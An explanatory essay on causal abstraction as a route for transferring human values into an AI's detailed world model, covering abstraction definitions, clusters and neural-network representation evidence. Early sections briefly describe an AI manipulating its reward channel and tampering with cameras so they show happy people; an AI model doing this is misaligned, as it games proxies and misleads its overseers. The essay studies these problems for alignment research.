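# Variable clusters and distributed representations in causal abstraction

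## How could a causal abstraction carry human values into an AI's model?

A causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simple one of the same system, under which the simple model correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the system. The usual example is a gas. A litre of gas holds roughly 10²² particles, so engineers reason about temperature and pressure instead of tracking the particles, and their predictions about what happens when they heat the gas match those of a full account of the particles. Most of the mathematics of causal abstraction dates from the mid-2010s onwards. Researchers have since used it to interpret neural networks, with the network as the detailed model and a short, readable algorithm as the simple one.

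The mathematics of causal abstraction might also help with values. People care about things like recovery from illness, which belong to a fairly simple picture of the world, while an AI may predict and plan with a far more detailed one. An abstraction that connects the two pictures would provide a way to score the AI's detailed states by human standards.

### When the AI's model has no variable for what people want

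*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early formal statement of the difficulty. De Blanc imagines an agent that uses classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. Someone then replaces its physics with quantum mechanics. Atoms are not basic objects in the new model, which may not refer to them at all, so the old goal has nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world.

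One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal over the agent's raw inputs, since those stay the same whatever model the agent adopts. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the reward is a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the same worry with an AI that predicts what some cameras will show. Certain actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. The AI's model would contain the information that somebody tampered with the cameras, but the images would not. ARC considered the core difficulty to be learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

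John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why the map is hard even to define. Human values depend mostly on latent variables, which a person infers but never observes directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. People care about the stranger's actual happiness, not their own estimate of it. Yet the variable "happiness of the stranger" exists only inside a human world model, and other models may have no counterpart to it. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that uses this person's world model will predict badly, but a better model may not contain any ghosts whose happiness the AI could increase.

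De Blanc's own remedy was a function φ that translates each state of the new model into a state of the old one (or a probability distribution over old states), so that the old utility function can be applied to the result. He tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions and then discovers that the corridor has five. His program searched for a φ that would let each model stand in for the other. It translated a state, predicted the effect of a move, translated back, and compared the result with the other model's direct prediction. It also compared the two models' predictions of what the agent would see. The search ran into several local optima, and the best of ten runs mapped the ends to the ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones. The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere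 else, as most people would expect. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is not computationally tractable for large models. His idea of composing a utility function with a translation has lasted better than his criterion for choosing the translation, and causal abstraction offers a different criterion.

### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves every other rule unchanged. If B represents whether a light bulb is lit, do(B = 0) could mean flipping the switch or unscrewing the bulb.

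A small medical example is enough to show how values enter. A person's model has two variables, T for "treated" and W for "well", and each takes the value +1 (yes) or −1 (no). T is an input, so the situation settles it. W copies T unless someone intervenes on W. The person wants the patient well and mildly dislikes the treatment itself, with its cost and side effects, and so has the utility function $U_H = 3W - T$. (H marks the high-level model, here the human's.)

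| T | W | U_H | How the state arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | treatment works as usual |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | no treatment, no recovery |
| −1 | +1 | 4 | only under an intervention on W |
| +1 | −1 | −4 | only under an intervention on W |

The undisturbed model never produces the best state or the worst state. As long as nobody intervenes on $W$, $W$ and $T$ are always equal, so $3W - T$ is indistinguishable from $2T$ or $2W$. Somebody who only watched could not tell which of the two variables the person cares about.

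### The square

Suppose that an AI represents the same patient in more detail, with a drug dose d in milligrams and a bacteria count c. In its model, a dose of 50 or more brings the count to zero, and a smaller dose leaves it at a million. This is the low-level model, L. Two functions connect L to the human's model. The state map τ turns each low-level state into a high-level one, with T = +1 if d is at least 50 and W = +1 if c is below a thousand. The intervention map ω pairs low-level interventions with high-level ones. For example, it pairs fixing the dose at 80 with do(T = +1), and fixing the count at zero with do(W = +1).

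Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) introduced the condition that such a pair must meet, called exact transformation, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. The condition is easiest to picture as a square.

```
 high-level intervention ω(i)  --- run H --->  high-level state
            ^                                         ^
            | ω                                       | τ
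            |                                         |
 low-level intervention i      --- run L --->  low-level state
```

There are two ways from the bottom left corner to the top right. One can intervene in the detailed model, let it respond, and translate the outcome. Or one can translate the intervention and let the simple model respond. The transformation is exact if both routes end at the same state for every intervention on the list. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write this as a single equation:

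$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the low-level model after intervention i, and Solve gives the state in which all of a model's rules hold at once. Rubenstein and colleagues stated the condition for probability distributions over states because their models include random noise. Geiger and colleagues drop the probabilities because they study neural networks, which they treat as deterministic.

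If an intervention fixes the dose at 80 milligrams, the detailed model gives a bacterial count of zero, and τ translates (80, 0) as treated and well. In the human model, W copies T, so do(T = +1) also gives treated and well. But if the threshold in τ is lowered to 40 milligrams, the pharmacology stays the same, and the dose is fixed at 45, the two results differ. The bacteria survive, so τ translates the detailed model's result as treated and ill, while the human model still predicts treated and well. The transformation is no longer exact because the translation is wrong.

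Rubenstein and colleagues put two further conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart; otherwise the human model would contain actions that nobody could carry out. ω must also preserve order, so if one low-level intervention does everything another does and fixes more variables as well, their high-level counterparts must stand in the same relation. Without this second condition, they could build a pair of models whose distributions all match even though ω pairs the untouched low-level system with a high-level system in which somebody has fixed a variable.

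Their example of a translation that fails outside the laboratory is total cholesterol. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but dietary experiments gave conflicting results about whether it raised or lowered the risk. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Two diets can raise the sum by the same amount but change the risk in opposite directions, so no single prediction for "raise total cholesterol" can be right for both. Sums and averages can still be good translations in other cases. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averaging is exact in a simple linear system if each detailed cause has the same total effect on the detailed outcomes, but LDL and HDL have opposite effects.

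Whether a translation between causal models is exact depends on which interventions are allowed, and exactness is easier to achieve when few are. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe 99 voters in three groups of 33, with a high-level model that keeps only each group's vote total. If the only allowed interventions are airing or withholding a campaign's two advertisements, the translation is exact. If fixing the vote of voter number 3 is also allowed, it is unclear which intervention on the group totals should correspond to it. They also object that the definition of exactness is too permissive, because ω, which maps interventions, is chosen separately from τ, which maps states, and a convenient choice of ω can hide differences between two models that most people would call essential.

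### The transferred utility

With a state map in hand, the transfer of values takes one line. The value of a low-level state x is the value that the person gives to its translation:

$$U_L(x) = U_H(\tau(x))$$

This is de Blanc's construction with τ in place of φ. An untreated patient whose infection clears for some other reason is in the low-level state (0, 0), which τ translates to T = −1 and W = +1, for a score of 4. A patient cured by 80 milligrams scores 2. A patient cured by 5,000 milligrams also scores 2, even if that dose damages the kidneys, because this τ computes W from the bacteria count and the human model has no other variable that could represent the damage.

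The formula accepts any τ, including a bad one. Suppose the translation swaps the two concepts, so that it determines "treated" from the bacteria count and "well" from the dose. For every patient whose count follows from the dose, the swapped translation gives the right utility, 2 or −2. For the untreated patient who recovers anyway, it gives −4 instead of 4. An AI that maximised this utility would seek out patients who take the drug and stay ill.

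Checking the square reveals the swap if the list of interventions includes some on the count alone. Under the swapped reading, fixing the count naturally corresponds to fixing T. W then follows T in the human model, but the dose does not change in the detailed model. This is why an exact transformation is required, rather than just a translation that fits the observed cases. How much can be concluded from an exact transformation about the transferred values still depends on the kind of map.

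### Two things that "the AI's model" can mean

The dose and the bacteria count are variables in a model of the world. A neural network's variables are its neurons' activations, and the trained weights fix the rules connecting them. The world model and the network are both causal models, and either could be called "the AI's low-level model", but an intervention means something different in each. Setting c to zero describes a patient whose infection has gone, whereas setting a neuron to 0.7 during a computation changes what the network computes next, perhaps including what it computes about the patient, but it doesn't change the patient's condition.

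Interpretability experiments study a network's neurons. Geiger and colleagues point out that conditions for this are favourable, since researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with weather or brains. But transferring human values requires translating the world model that the activations encode. Evidence about the neurons helps with this only when combined with an argument about how they encode the world.

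That argument can fail even when the experiments succeed, because the order of causes in a network need not match the order of causes in the world it represents. Suppose a network is given a chart showing that the patient has recovered (W) and infers that she probably had the drug (T). It computes its value for W before its value for T, so W causes T among the neurons, whereas T causes W in any sensible world model. Where the two orders match, the translation can proceed in stages, from neurons to world model and then from world model to human concepts. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a chain of exact transformations is itself exact.

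It is also unclear how far networks contain a single world model. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay from January 2023, argues that capable AIs will converge on one, but concedes that the evidence was then mixed. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model gave the new location when prompted about the tower, but did not mention the tower when prompted about Rome. This would be hard to explain if the model drew on a single store of facts about Rome, although the language models studied are now several generations old.

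Even a unified world model might not have a usable τ. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth describes a bad case in which a faithful translation of human concepts is too long to fit in the AI's system. He assigns a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent to the view, which he ascribes to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AIs will think in fundamentally alien terms where it matters. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but that he expects larger mismatches for concepts that depend on the thinker's own make-up, such as "easy to understand" and human values. On that view, T in the medical example is probably easy to translate and W is hard.

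### Must the state map respect clusters?

The state map in the medical example computes T from the dose alone and W from the bacteria count alone, so each human concept has its own cluster of low-level variables and no variable serves two concepts. The definition of an exact transformation doesn't require this, but constructive abstraction does. That is the strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, and the one they expected to be most useful in practice. Geiger and colleagues consider the ban on overlap a shortcoming of the existing theory, because interpretability researchers typically find that concepts are spread across many neurons and that the same neurons contribute to several concepts. If an AI's variables are like that, a τ that gives each concept its own cluster may not exist, while one without that restriction may be easy to find. Does τ have to meet that restriction before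 anyone should rely on the utilities it transfers?

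## Why does constructive abstraction give each concept its own cluster of variables?

Beckers and Halpern started from the exact transformations of Rubenstein and colleagues, not from clusters. They found pairs of models that satisfy that definition although they have little to do with each other, so they tightened it and looked for new counterexamples. Constructive abstraction is the last of the five definitions in this series, and it is so strict because of the problems with the earlier ones.

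### Closing the loopholes

An exact transformation only has to work for the probabilities that come with the two models, so almost any two models can be related by one, even a model of an infection and a model of the tides. If nobody ever intervenes and each model's background conditions are certain, each model has only one possible outcome. A τ that maps every state of the infection model to the tide model's one outcome is then exact, because both routes around the square end at that outcome. To address this, Beckers and Halpern define a *uniform transformation*, which must be exact for every probability distribution over the low-level background conditions. In effect, the square must hold separately in every context, meaning every complete setting of those conditions.

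With a uniform transformation, the modeller still chooses ω. Suppose that in one model recovery W copies treatment T, while in another T and W have separate outside causes and no connection. The first model allows only interventions that set T, and the second allows only interventions that set T and W to the same value. Let τ change nothing, and let ω pair "set T to +1" with "set both to +1". Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although the treatment works only in the first. Beckers and Halpern also found that the supposedly simpler model could contain an extra variable with no counterpart in the detailed one.

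They fixed both problems in the definition of a *τ-abstraction*. It requires τ to be surjective, which means that every high-level state is the translation of some low-level state. It also takes ω out of the modeller's hands and computes it from τ. For an intervention that fixes the variables X at the values x, let Rst(x) be the set of all states compatible with those values, whatever the other variables do. Then

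$$\omega_\tau(X = x) = (Y = y) \quad \text{if} \quad \tau(\mathrm{Rst}(x)) = \mathrm{Rst}(y)$$

If no high-level setting y satisfies the condition, the intervention has no translation. In the medical example, fixing the dose at 80 milligrams leaves the bacteria count free. The states compatible with this intervention translate to "treated and well" and "treated and ill", which are exactly the states compatible with T = +1. The condition therefore determines that fixing the dose at 80 milligrams translates to do(T = +1).

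We still have to choose which interventions go on the list. The swapped translation, which reads "treated" from the bacteria count and "well" from the dose, shows why this choice matters. Suppose the list contains only leaving the patient alone and interventions that fix both the dose and the count. When the patient is left alone, the two variables agree, so the swap makes no difference. An intervention that fixes every variable leaves the model nothing to compute, so any translation passes. The swapped translation is therefore a τ-abstraction for this list, even though it assigns the wrong utility to the untreated patient who recovers.

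*Strong abstraction* also removes this choice. The list must include every low-level intervention that has a translation, and the translations must cover every possible high-level intervention. The list must therefore include fixing the count alone, and the swapped translation fails on that intervention.

### The definition of a cluster

Constructive abstraction adds a condition on the form of τ. Let the high-level variables be Y₁ to Yₙ. A strong abstraction is constructive if one can divide the low-level variables into disjoint clusters Z₁ to Zₙ₊₁, the first n of them non-empty, with one function per concept:

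$$\tau(z_1, \dots, z_n, z_{n+1}) = (\tau_1(z_1), \dots, \tau_n(z_n))$$

The function τ₁ computes Y₁ from the first cluster alone, and each of the other functions likewise uses only its own cluster. The last cluster has no such function. It holds any variables the translation ignores, and it may be empty, as it is in the medical example. If the AI's model in that example had a variable for kidney damage, the variable would go in this last cluster.

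Beckers and Halpern's election with 99 voters has larger clusters. The detailed model has 102 variables: two advertisements, 99 votes and the overall total. The simple model has six: the two advertisements, the vote totals of the three groups, and who won. Each advertisement is a cluster by itself. The 33 votes in each group form a cluster whose function adds them up. The overall total is also a cluster, and its function checks whether the total is at least 50.

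Suppose someone fixes all 33 votes in the first group, with 20 in favour and 13 against. This corresponds to setting the group's total to 20. There are about 573 million ways to choose the 20 supporters, and the abstraction holds only if every choice has the same effect on who wins. They all do, because each vote counts once. If voter 3's vote counted double, two of these choices could produce different winners, and the group's total would no longer be a good variable.

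Now suppose someone fixes only voter 3's vote, setting it to "in favour". The group's total can still be anything from 1 to 33, but not 0. No setting of the high-level variables means "anything except 0", so this intervention has no translation.

The formula for ω_τ has a flaw when values are unbounded. Suppose a cluster's function averages two real numbers and an intervention fixes one of them at 5. The other number can still bring the average to any value, so the formula translates the intervention as doing nothing, although it usually changes the average. Taken literally, the definition excludes even the linear averaging system that Beckers and Halpern list as a constructive abstraction.

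*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) avoids this by translating only interventions on whole clusters. It also separates grouping variables from grouping values, two steps that Beckers and Halpern's definition combines. In its example, a study of restaurant meals and body mass index, the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish (C, F and P) form one cluster, and the restaurant goes into the unused cluster. The values are then grouped by calories, 4C + 9F + 4P, so five grams of carbohydrate and five grams of protein both count as 20 calories. The paper also requires that the clusters can be put in causal order, so that no cluster is both upstream and downstream of another.

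The reason for using clusters is practical. Earlier definitions can be used to check whether one given model abstracts another, but in most applications nobody has the true detailed model. Explicit clusters show which low-level quantities have a high-level counterpart. The probability that a dish contains five grams of carbohydrate, for example, has none. Explicit clusters also allow a neural network to learn the high-level model from data about the low-level variables, given some assumptions about the causal order of the clusters.

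### What disjointness buys

Because no variable belongs to two clusters, we can set the values in each cluster independently and produce any combination of concepts, including those that never occur in the system without intervention. We need those combinations, such as an untreated patient who recovers, to tell which concept a person cares about.

Beckers and Halpern give an example where overlap prevents this. A picture has 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, and the two concepts are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The 2,500 pixels in the upper left quarter count towards both. If the whole upper half is black, at least 2,500 pixels in the left half are black too. The two counts therefore can't be set independently, so the map is not a strong abstraction. A utility equal to the upper count minus the left count could reach 5,000 if the counts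 were independent, but no picture scores more than 2,500. Beckers and Halpern note that merging the two counts into a single count of the black pixels in both halves gives a strong abstraction. But the merged count cannot express a utility that treats the two halves differently.

Disjoint clusters also make it simple to set a concept. To make the patient well, one fixes a named variable, the bacteria count, without needing to know the dose. Setting one concept does not directly set the variables in other clusters, but it may still change them. For example, fixing the dose changes the count through the drug's action, and the human model predicts that change.

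In a model of an object with a velocity, a height and a mass, the concepts of kinetic energy (½mv²) and potential energy (9.81mh) share the mass. Fixing the mass and velocity fixes the kinetic energy, but changing the mass also changes the potential energy. If only the mass is fixed, any pair of energies is still possible for some velocity and height, so the formula for translating interventions treats this one as doing nothing, even though both energies change. Beckers and Halpern conclude that this is not a strong abstraction. It becomes a τ-abstraction if the list of allowed interventions contains only leaving the object alone and fixing all three variables, although fixing all three does not test the abstraction.

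Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, gives a more philosophical reason for clusters. He wants causal models to be realistic, meaning that each variable stands for a real property and that any group of variables can in principle be set to any values. The second condition excludes logically connected variables, since some combinations of their values are impossible. He then states, in a parenthesis and without proof, that only constructive maps can satisfy these conditions.

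Beckers is plainly right about the pixel counts, but the energies are a harder case. Every combination of kinetic and potential energy is physically possible, and an experimenter can change the kinetic energy alone by choosing a velocity to suit the object's mass. This is not a hard intervention, though, because the required velocity depends on the mass. The case for clusters is therefore weaker for someone who accepts such flexible interventions than for someone who insists that setting a concept must mean fixing particular low-level variables at particular values.

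### When the fit is only approximate

Few real abstractions are exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures the error by computing two results for every allowed intervention in every context. The first comes from intervening on the detailed model and translating the outcome into the simple model's variables. The second comes from translating the intervention and applying it to the simple model. If the largest distance between the two results is at most α, the simple model is an approximate abstraction with error α.

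The ideal gas law is approximate because it falsely assumes that particles collide without friction, but its step from their energies to temperature is exact. Beckers and colleagues ask when an approximate abstraction can be split in this way, into a change to the low-level model and an exact abstraction of the changed model. They prove in Theorem 5.6 that this is always possible if τ is constructive and the models are finite. An algorithm finds the changed model in time polynomial in the product of the number of allowed interventions and the number of contexts.

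In the proof, the algorithm translates each intervention into the human model, computes that model's response, and picks low-level values that translate back to that response. It can pick the values for each cluster separately because the clusters do not overlap, and it copies the causal order of the clusters from the human model.

Without clusters, such a model may not exist. In one of their examples, τ records whether a and b differ and whether b and c differ, so b counts towards both concepts. In the human model, neither pair ever differs, even when someone sets a or b. For this to hold exactly, setting a would have to change b and setting b would have to change a, which is impossible in a model without causal loops.

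The theorem helps less with transferring values than it may seem to. The algorithm corrects the AI's model to fit the human's, but the AI plans with its original model, and nothing limits how far the corrected model is from that one. Correcting the human model instead can be impossible, even with clusters. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ in which X₁ and X₃ share a cluster, which makes that cluster both a cause and an effect of X₂. Xia and Bareinboim's ordering condition would forbid this. The algorithm is also polynomial only relative to the size of a list of interventions, which can be enormous. For example, one group of 33 voters can be fixed in 2³³ ways, or about 8.6 billion.

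### Is every strong abstraction constructive?

Every constructive abstraction is strong by definition. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong abstraction is also constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions, which they do not specify.

Strong abstraction needs at least one further condition to guarantee separate clusters. Beckers and Halpern discuss a map from three binary variables to two, where Y₁ is 1 if X₁ or X₃ is 1, and Y₂ is 1 if X₂ or X₃ is 1, so the concepts share X₃. If the three variables vary independently, the map is not a strong abstraction, because fixing X₃ at 0 translates to leaving the high-level model alone, yet makes it more likely that both concepts are 0. But if every variable in both models is always 1 unless someone intervenes, the map is a strong abstraction without separate clusters. Each low-level variable can be left alone, set to 0 or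 set to 1, which gives 27 possible interventions. Of these, 24 have a translation, the square holds for all 24, and they cover every high-level intervention. Fixing X₃ at 0 no longer causes a problem because it doesn't change Y₁ or Y₂ while X₁ and X₂ are both 1. The further condition would presumably exclude models whose variables never vary without intervention.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, claim to give examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. The examples come from the study of neural networks, so they would be important if they worked. In the first, a network stores two concepts along perpendicular directions that do not line up with its neurons. For instance, one concept could be the sum of two neurons' activations and the other the difference. In the second, a network stores three concepts along three directions in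 a two-dimensional space.

Englberger and Dhami treat a strong abstraction as a constructive one without the requirement that τ divides into separate functions. They do not check their examples against Beckers and Halpern's definition, and neither example meets it. In the first, fixing one neuron at 3 leaves the other free, so the sum and the difference can still vary, but they always add up to 6. Fixing either concept would leave a different set of possible states, so the intervention has no translation. Fixing both neurons sets both concepts. Strong abstraction requires a hard intervention that sets one concept alone, but no hard intervention on the neurons does this.

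The second example fails earlier, because a linear map from two dimensions to three cannot be surjective. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, for example, the three measured values always add up to zero, so no state of the network has all three concepts at 1. So neither example counts against the conjecture, whatever its technical conditions turn out to be.

If the conjecture is true, giving up clusters always means giving up some interventions, except in cases the technical conditions exclude. Some high-level interventions may have no low-level counterpart, as with the pixel counts and the sum and difference of two neurons. Or some low-level interventions may have a translation that gives the wrong prediction, as with the mass, so the modeller has to disallow them. Both losses concern interventions on the original variables. Describing the two neurons by their sum and difference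 instead gives each concept its own variable again, which is the idea behind distributed abstraction.

### What can happen inside a cluster

The definition limits which variables a concept may depend on, but not how it depends on them. The function τ₁ can be a simple threshold or a table with a billion entries. This is a serious gap for the transfer of values, and it appears even in the medical example.

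In the AI's model, the drug leaves the bacteria count at either zero or a million. τ has to map zero to "well" and a million to "ill", or the human model would make wrong predictions about treatment. It can map any count in between to either value. Suppose it maps 900,000 to "well". Fixing the count at 900,000 then translates to do(W = +1), the human model gives W = +1 and leaves T unchanged, and the square commutes. The abstraction is constructive and exact, but an AI that maximises the transferred utility has no reason to prefer a count of zero to one of 900,000.

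The gap narrows if the human model includes effects of recovery. Suppose patients in the human model also go home when they are well, while in the AI's model only patients with fewer than a thousand bacteria go home. A patient with 900,000 bacteria would stay in hospital, so reading their state as "well" would lead to a wrong prediction. Each further effect in the human model rules out more bad functions. But something that people value for its own sake may have few effects in their model, and then the square does little to determine how to recognise it.

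A reasonable function can also cover cases that nobody had in mind. Beckers and colleagues mention setting a room to 70 degrees Fahrenheit by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. The average temperature is right, so the function translates this state to "70 degrees", and a transferred utility rates the room as perfectly comfortable. They suggest weighting the ways of carrying out an intervention by their likelihood, since an ordinary heater with a fan warms a room fairly evenly. This is sensible for predicting what a heater will do, but less reassuring when an AI picks the method, because it may favor the unlikely methods.

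A high-level human model can be wrong even when its clusters are good. Xia and Bareinboim describe a cancer drug given in two doses. Wealthier patients are more likely to take both doses, and the drug helps only wealthier patients. The two doses form one cluster (a patient counts as treated after both), recovery forms another, and wealth goes into the unused cluster. The high-level model matches the observed data exactly, including the recovery rate of about 85 per cent among treated patients. But if everyone took both doses, only 50 per cent would recover, which the model gets wrong. A model with the same two variables and a hidden common cause would get this right, so the error does not come from the clusters. Observations alone are not enough to distinguish the two models.

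Beckers raises a doubt that applies to any τ, with or without clusters. He argues that for many everyday concepts, such as "civil war", "inflation" and "being grateful", no stable map from finer variables exists, not even an undiscovered one. People use such words without ever having decided which detailed states they cover. If "well" is a concept of this kind, someone has to make that decision before the cluster can have a function.

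## Do neural networks keep concepts in separate clusters?

The clusters so far have all come from models whose variables had names from the start, such as a dose, a bacteria count or a vote. The neurons in a neural network have no such names, and only experiments can settle whether human concepts correspond to separate groups of neurons.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) distinguish three hypotheses about how networks store information in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The privileged basis hypothesis holds that networks store information in individual neurons, in which case constructive abstraction's clusters can be groups of neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that information lies in linear subspaces, which are directions or flat planes in activation space that need not line up with any neuron. The non-linear representation hypothesis allows information to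 take curved or other non-linear forms. Different concepts in the same network could fit different hypotheses.

### Where single neurons matter

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why individual neurons should matter in some parts of a network and not in others. Suppose a network represents each word by a list of numbers. Multiplying all the lists by an invertible matrix and undoing this in the next layer's weights changes every coordinate but not the network's behaviour, so the original coordinates have no special status. But if a layer applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, the same change would alter what the network computes. Such a layer has a privileged basis, which makes concepts more likely to line up with its neurons during training.

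Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have a privileged basis in their MLP layers but not in their residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

Some neurons have a clear meaning. Elhage and colleagues mention curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier, and Sutter and colleagues cite a 2015 finding of a single meaningful neuron in a language model. But Sutter and colleagues consider most of the evidence for the privileged basis hypothesis indirect. Much of it comes from individual neurons with unusually large activations, which suggest that neurons are special but don't show that each concept has its own neuron.

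There are also many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2022 that neurons with one clean meaning seemed rare in large language models. One possible reason is that concepts lie along directions that don't match individual neurons. Another is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. The first problem is easy to fix by changing coordinates, but the second is not.

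### Concepts spread over several neurons

Suppose a network stores the two concepts of the medical example, treated (T) and well (W), in two neurons:

$$h_1 = \frac{T+W}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{T-W}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| T | W | h₁ | h₂ | Utility 3W − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1.41 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 | −4 |

Neither neuron alone determines T or W across all four states. Only the first two states occur without intervention, and in those h₁ determines both concepts and h₂ is always zero. A researcher who recorded the network only on ordinary patients might therefore conclude that the first neuron stores recovery and the second does nothing, because they would not see the other two states, in both of which h₁ is zero.

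The two neurons together determine T and W, since T = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and W = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Substituting these into the utility gives √2·h₁ − 2√2·h₂, so h₂, the neuron that seemed to do nothing, has twice the weight of h₁ in magnitude.

Changing the value of one concept also requires changing both neurons. Making a treated patient ill without changing the treatment moves the neurons' values from (1.41, 0) to (0, 1.41). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives T and W their own coordinates.

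There is good evidence that real networks store many concepts along directions or in small subspaces. An early example is arithmetic on word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reviews later work that found linear representations of the truth of statements and of longitude and latitude. But being able to read a concept off the activations doesn't show that the network uses it, so interventions are better evidence.

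Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, intervened on Meta's open-weight language model Llama-3.1-8B as it answered questions such as which month comes six months after August. They searched for a small subspace that holds the starting month and replaced its contents with those from another question. This is an interchange intervention, in which a network runs on one input while part of its internal state is set to the value it has on another input. For example, if the question is "two months after April" and the starting month is replaced with October from another question, the model should answer December.

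For months, weekdays and hours, such interventions just before the MLP at layer 18 gave the predicted answer more than 95 per cent of the time. They worked for both the starting point and the number of steps. The best subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours, so a "linear" concept here can occupy more than one direction.

### More concepts than dimensions

A network uses superposition when it stores more concepts than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to do this. Each network compressed a list of numbers x, called features, into a shorter list h = Wx, where W is now a matrix of weights. It was trained to reconstruct x by computing ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of learned constants and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity,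 and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1.

Given five features of varying importance and two dimensions to store them in, the network stored more features as sparsity increased. When the features were rarely zero, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

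Three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions form an equilateral triangle, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. Writing one unit of the first concept, by moving the activation one unit along its direction, therefore changes the three linear readings by

$$(1,\; -0.5,\; -0.5)$$

If only one concept is present, ReLU removes the two negative readings and recovery is perfect. If the first two are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both are recovered at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were present.

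This interference would distort a transferred utility. Suppose the three concepts are "treated" (T), "well" (W) and "kidneys damaged", and the AI applies 3W − T to the linear readings. Writing one unit of "treated" should lower the utility by 1. But the reading for W also falls by 0.5, so the utility falls by 2.5.

No rotation can fix this, because a plane has only two perpendicular axes and a rotation leaves the concepts 120 degrees apart. Reading W along some other direction doesn't work either, because ignoring the other two concepts would require a direction perpendicular to both of theirs, and the plane has none.

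Larger networks have room for more concepts. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. If the cosine between two directions is 0.01, writing one unit of one concept shifts the other's reading by only 0.01. The risk is that these small errors add up. A hundred such concepts could together shift a reading by 1.

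Correlations between features affect which ones interfere. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always appeared together. The network stored features from the same set along nearly perpendicular directions, while features from different sets overlapped. If real networks do the same, concepts that usually occur together may be easy to separate on ordinary inputs.

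But when a network has very little space, correlated features can merge. For two correlated features a and b, the toy networks sometimes kept only (a + b)/√2 and dropped (a − b)/√2, which are the formulas for h₁ and h₂ in the medical example. A network trained only on ordinary patients would lose nothing by dropping h₂. But it could not represent the untreated patient who recovers, and changing coordinates would not restore the missing information.

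These networks are tiny and their data are artificial. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far the results generalise to real networks.

### Concepts on a circle

A concept can also need several dimensions because of its own shape. Engels and colleagues looked for such concepts with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions and looked at the shapes the activations formed within each group. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they found separate circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order.

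They also defined a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. Real data meet these two conditions only to a degree. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined score for the two conditions.

The difficulty with a circle is easy to see from its coordinates. Put Monday at angle zero and each following day about 51 degrees further round:

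| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second coordinate | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. Tilting the axis slightly would give the seven days different values, but their order would start Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday. On a continuous circle, every axis gives some pairs of points the same value.

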